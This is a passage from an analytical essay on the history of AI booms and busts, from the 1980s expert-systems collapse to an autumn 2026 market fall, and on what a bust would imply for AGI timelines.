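Inflated expectations alone were not enough to cause a bust, since relational databases raised them too and did not collapse. These databases store information in linked tables and let users ask for data without specifying how the computer should find it. Haigh points out that both databases and expert systems started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. In both fields, laboratories built impressive prototypes, university-connected start-ups sold the software, and the work won Turing Awards, the ACM's highest prize. Yet relational databases became standard equipment in business, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful companies in the world.

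Haigh argues that the difference arose because most companies could not develop the expertise to use expert-system software well. Expert-system tools also required more work from each new customer than database software did. The same database program can hold an airline's bookings or a hospital's records, and most companies already had the data. An expert-system tool came with no knowledge of the customer's business, so somebody had to interview specialists, write the rules and keep correcting them.

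This is only one comparison, and Haigh does not measure how extravagant the two sets of promises were. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions, a bigger promise than faster access to company records. Hype may therefore still have made the fall worse, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that hype alone caused it, since bold promises did databases little harm once the product was useful and customers could run it.

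### Drew McDermott's worst case, five years on

Drew McDermott's 1984 scenario was set in 1989. Haigh's judgement that events followed it closely is less accurate in the details.

| The worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA dropped the vehicle project at the end of 1987. The programme as a whole lost much of its AI funding but lasted until 1993. |
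| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | The project missed its main goals, but the government kept it going until 1992. |
| Every start-up fails | Several software vendors closed in 1987 and 1988, and most Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Others were doing well in 1990, including Aion, which sold mainframe tools. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments later left the field. In 1990 IBM, DEC and Sun still saw expert systems as a promising way to sell computers, according to Cutter Information Corp. |
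| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | DARPA made deep cuts, but AI funding in South Korea rose. |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, choosing names such as "machine learning" and "knowledge-based systems". |

Drew McDermott correctly predicted the direction of events, and his prediction about renaming was the most accurate. He was wrong to say "every" and "all", and some of the failures came after 1989. Expert systems also outlasted many of the companies that sold them. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, nearly all in papers that had appeared since 1986. Those records do not show how long the systems lasted, and a later British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that organisations made very little use of them, often for routine work.

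### The slump and the work that continued

Interest in AI did fall for a long time. Haigh again cites Google's count of phrases in printed works. At its peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases then dropped steeply, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining. In 1994, the Turing Award went to Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, who had built speech-recognition systems at Carnegie Mellon. No Turing Award from 1995 to 2010 was for work in AI.

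Both measures probably exaggerate the slump in research. A count of the phrase misses researchers who had renamed their work, and the Turing Award often comes long after the achievement. Feigenbaum received his when the expert-systems industry was already in decline. Neither measure tracks funding, and Haigh gives no annual funding totals for these two decades, so the length of the funding slump is less certain than that of the slump in interest.

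Conditions also varied by country. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The teaching of AI also expanded. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, offered AI as an advanced option, mainly for master's students. Its 1991 curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every computer science student, with nine hours of lectures, the same as databases. When Haigh studied at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, four members of staff taught AI and the subject felt well established.

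They taught mostly symbolic AI. One leading textbook of the 1980s dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and another never mentioned them. Researchers who worked on neural networks and other learning methods used labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", partly because they feared the AI label and partly because "AI" had come to mean symbolic methods and so did not describe their work well. The research that led to the deep learning of the 2010s, which uses neural networks with many layers, began in the 1980s and continued through the winter under these other names. Haigh argues in another Communications of the ACM column that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches even helped, by making room for new ideas.

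The late 1980s fit the pattern of hype and collapse much better than the 1970s. An industry shrank, the field's main American sponsor moved its funding elsewhere, and public interest stayed low for some twenty years. Overpromising was one of several causes. The collapse mainly affected expert systems and the businesses built around them, and anyone who judged machine intelligence in general by it would have overlooked the neural network research already under way.

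## 2012 to 2026: the story in arguments about an AI bubble and AGI

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks, which leading AI textbooks had once ignored, became the centre of a new boom, and technology companies hired the main researchers and bought their start-ups. By 2018, people were forecasting a third winter.

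### Forecasts of a third winter

In May 2018, Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, published a blog post titled *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He argued that deep learning was getting small improvements out of very large increases in computing power, and that self-driving cars, its most visible promise, were nowhere near ready. He wrote that the winter, like a stock-market crash, was almost certain to come at some point, but that no one could predict when.

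Piekniewski was mostly right about the cars. Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021, and in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving company. Funding for self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently", 2026). But the money went to other kinds of AI, and by 2026 self-driving companies were raising more than they had in 2021.

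The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the metaphor differently in *AI and Its New Winter* (2020). He described a winter as the stage when companies and journalists stop exaggerating and work out what AI can really do. Since seasons return, he argued, people should prepare for the next one. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that started a new round of excitement.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, argued that making neural networks larger would not alone make them reliable, and that researchers should combine them with symbolic methods. He did not forecast a funding collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight months later and larger models kept improving, so any limit was at least much further off than the title suggested, though his criticism of their reliability has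 held up better.

In August 2023 Marcus turned to the finances of generative AI in an essay called *What if Generative AI Turned Out to Be a Dud?* and a follow-up. Marcus (2026) recalls in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that he predicted companies using similar methods and data would be unable to keep a technical lead, fight price wars and struggle to make a profit. He considers all this confirmed. The suggestion that generative AI would be a dud was clearly wrong about demand. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The suggestion may still be right about profit, since Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of that was a one-off charge.

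The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned his readers in January 2024 that another AI winter might come soon. Global private investment in AI rose from $104.3 billion in 2023 to $344.7 billion in 2025.

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh compares this boom with its predecessors. He treats AI as a brand that has passed from one technology to another, and asks in his subtitle whether it has gone from "engines of logic" to "engines of bullshit". Developers built symbolic programs to draw valid conclusions, whereas language models produce plausible text that may be false. If the two booms share little except a name, the failure of expert systems is weak evidence about neural networks. The booms also differ in scale. In 1985 corporations spent a little over $1 billion on AI, and governments were still paying for most of the basic research.

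### The market fall of autumn 2026

Share prices began to fall in October 2026, after more than a year of public argument about a bubble. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had reached its record on 6 October. On 5 November, just after the Democrats won the midterm elections, the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The main index of chip makers lost 12.25% that day and another 10.73% on 20 November. By 4 December it was about 36% below its June record (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*) and roughly 7% below its level in late April, which erased the very steep rise between those months.

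Investors gave mostly political and financial reasons. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) mentions higher interest rates, smaller data-centre companies' trouble borrowing, and the fear that the new Congress would slow construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell again on 12 November after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned (Betz, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026).

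Some of the bad news did concern demand. Citing press reports, Ehsan writes that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Two flat months are limited evidence, but a boom on this scale depends on continued sales growth.

In October two officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had described how a fall could lead to further falls. In a circular deal, a supplier such as a chip maker invests in an AI company, which commits to buying the supplier's products. Some of the revenue the supplier expects is therefore money it invested itself. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt exchanged for $1.4 trillion in promised future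 revenue. If one of the AI companies got into trouble, its suppliers would have to lower their revenue forecasts and write down their stakes, and the debt would lose value too.

Marcus (2026) thought the collapse had already begun. In *Game over, man*, published on 16 November, he argued that Nvidia had been financing the boom and would now stop, and that its customers could not keep buying chips that earned them no profit. Such reliance on Nvidia is a modern version of the field's old dependence on a few rich sponsors such as DARPA. Marcus also doubted that Anthropic could easily sell shares three days later, in the middle of a crash and at a valuation its finances did not justify.

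Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in a stock-market flotation, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on a day when the main American indexes hit seven-month lows. One day's trading doesn't show whether the price was sensible, so Marcus could still be right about the valuation. But in a winter like that of the late 1980s, a company like this would not have found buyers.

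In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) separates the financial question from the technical one. He calls AI "a remarkable technology" but doubts that the companies paying for it will capture enough of the benefits. He leaves open whether the boom is a bubble. If it is one and it bursts, he thinks a recession is almost certain, probably a worse one than after the dot-com boom of the 1990s, with unemployment staying high for years.

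Technical results kept coming while share prices fell. On 24 November, the day the chip index lost 7.88%, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply two very large matrices grows with their size. Researchers had worked on that problem for decades, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The index lost another 6.4% on 4 December. Six papers bearing that date describe how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar covered them in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). These results suggest that share prices are a poor measure of what AI can do, but they don't show that progress would survive years of scarce funding, because companies had paid for the computing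 behind them before the crash.

### A count of promises and funding

The Huxiu article is the most ambitious attempt so far to test the boom-and-bust story with numbers. 动察Beating, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, produced it. Its database covers 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 239 public promises with a target year, going back to 1958.

By the article's count, AI companies and researchers kept about 10% of their promises on time. That percentage is based on only the 124 of 239 promises for which the article gives an outcome: 13 were kept on time, 5 were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 are still unkept. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, and 95 were about self-driving cars, so the figure partly reflects the record of one person and one product.

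The article also offers a rule of thumb that a promise of three years means ten or more in practice. This seems to be based on the 89 unkept promises, for which the median time elapsed so far is 3.7 times the time promised. Leaving out all the kept promises is bound to make the delay look longer. The five that were kept late took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised.

动察Beating found that investors abandon particular kinds of AI much more often than they abandon AI as a whole. Funding for a category fell by more than half from one year to the next in 14 of the 84 cases it could compare. Funding for computer vision peaked in 2020 and dropped 67% over the next two years. Total private investment in AI fell only 28% between 2021 and 2023, then more than tripled by 2025.

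The article concludes that capital has not left AI as a whole since the late 1980s, the only period it counts as a true winter. It says that money and people left together then, and attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. But its data on total private investment start in 2013, so they cover only one boom and one mild dip and cannot rule out a long funding slump in the 1990s and 2000s. Shifting money from one kind of AI to another may also protect the field less now. AI's share of American venture capital rose from 35.3% in 2021 to 82.7% in 2026, and if investors lost confidence in language models, few other parts of AI would be large enough to absorb that money.

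### From past busts to distant AGI

Sceptics seldom set out the whole argument from AI winters against short timelines. Assembled from its usual parts, it goes like this:

1. Earlier AI booms rested on exaggerated promises and ended in busts.
2. The present boom also rests on exaggerated promises, so it will end in a bust.
3. When money leaves AI, progress slows down for a decade or more.
4. So AGI is a long way off, and its dangers need little attention now.

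Brooks's warning about coats relies on the first two steps. The last step has had prominent supporters. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, wrote in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026) that rogue technology will not kill us and that the real danger is to financial stability. The writer Cory Doctorow made the same contrast a year earlier in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), where he agreed with a student who asked whether a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies with no way to become profitable.

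The first step is half right, since the bust of the late 1980s is well documented and the one in the 1970s is doubtful. Two cases would prove little even if both were certain. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, gives the chance of a bust after the next boom as

(busts + 1) / (booms + 2).

The rule assumes that every underlying rate of busts is equally likely before anyone has seen a case. Two busts in two booms give (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 3/4. If the 1970s do not count as a bust, the answer is (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 1/2, which is also what the rule gives with no cases. Dropping the 1960s boom as well leaves one bust in one boom, which gives 2/3.

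None of these numbers shows when a bust would come. Piekniewski could have calculated the same 3/4 in 2018, because no boom ended between then and 2026. Anyone who stayed out of AI from 2018 for fear of a bust would have missed eight years of growth.

The choice of reference class matters more than the arithmetic. Fortune (2025) cites the economist Carlota Perez, who found that major new technologies since the late eighteenth century each had a bubble and a crash, and left behind things such as railways and personal computers. In that class, a bust is close to normal and is almost no evidence against the technology. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, describes one such boom in which the enthusiasts were right about the technology's potential, but its pioneers could not count on profits.

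Marcus supports the second step with an argument that does not depend on past winters. He argues that language models lack world models, meaning internal representations of how things work, and cannot be reliable without them. Unreliability limits their profits, so he expects the boom to "begin to unwind" once investors understand this. He told Communications of the ACM that the systems break down on problems far enough from their training data. This argument is better than counting booms because it gives a cause that researchers can check. A crash therefore supports his view only if unreliability caused it. Interest rates and an election caused much of the November 2026 crash, though OpenAI's flat revenue could be a sign of what he describes.

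The third step fits the history badly, because neural network research continued under other names through the slump after 1987. But today's AI needs far more money than that research did, so a bust could hurt it more.

### What a bust would change

The most direct effect would be on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates how much this would affect AI progress. It measures progress by task length, the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. Since 2019, both task length and the computing power available to AI developers have grown at fairly steady exponential rates. Better algorithms also contributed to progress, but finding them takes experiments, which also need computing power. In the paper's model, the two growth rates are therefore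 proportional, so if computing power started doubling half as often, task length would too.

The paper then applies an OpenAI projection in which the growth of computing power slows towards 2030. Under this projection, AI that can do month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives about seven years later than it would if the trend continued unchanged. The slowdown alone causes this delay, and a crash would presumably lengthen it. But the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through better software alone. This omission matters more now that AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

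How soon a bust would have this effect depends on how data centres are funded. A report from the Institute for New Economic Thinking cites a JP Morgan projection that they will need about $700 billion in 2026, which the largest technology companies could probably cover from their own cash and high-quality bonds. By 2030 the projected need exceeds $1.4 trillion a year, more than those sources can currently supply. A pullback in lending would therefore do less damage in 2027 than in 2030. Existing data centres would keep running, perhaps under new owners who had bought them cheaply.

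Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had reached a related conclusion in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He argued that computing power and the number of AI researchers cannot keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows and it could take much longer. If so, people who expect AGI soon should agree with the sceptics that a bust in the next year or two would be good evidence that AGI is further off, because it would bring the slowdown forward.

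A longer wait for AGI wouldn't necessarily make the danger small. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that sceptics who once placed human-level AI many decades away now often say ten or twenty years. If preparing for AGI takes a long time, a ten-year delay is a reason to spend those years preparing. People who doubt language models can still worry about risk. Marcus himself signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

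Todd had also warned in 2024 that AI shares could crash without any change in AI's long-run prospects, and that people worried about AI would then look foolish and lose some of their funding. Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. Within days, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that the "doomer" story had been wrong, because the leading models were closely matched and none was pulling ahead by improving itself. His point about competition was fair, but several companies can approach dangerous capabilities at the same time, and one disappointing release was poor evidence that they had stopped.

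Todd later checked 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), and his results count against the view that hype is the main error in AI. Predictions by the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) were too low by the most. AI experts' predictions were also too low, and company leaders' were slightly too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they scored 94% by September.

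This need not contradict the 10% of promises kept on time, because the two counts cover different things. Todd scored forecasts of revenue and test results over a short period of rapid growth. The Huxiu promises span almost seventy years and come largely from people selling products that have to work in the physical world. Someone could reasonably trust a forecast of next year's test scores and distrust a date for a robot taxi. Todd's count also stops just before the market fell and OpenAI's growth stalled, so his revenue result may look less impressive in another year.

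In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think it will affect society slowly because people and organisations change slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified, such as mathematics, and open-ended ones. Their position lets sceptics doubt that AI is about to remake society without predicting a winter, and a fall in share prices would neither confirm nor refute it. They disagree with people who hold short timelines mostly about AI research itself. If AI can automate that research, it may improve a great deal before slower institutions have much influence. The three take this possibility seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence.
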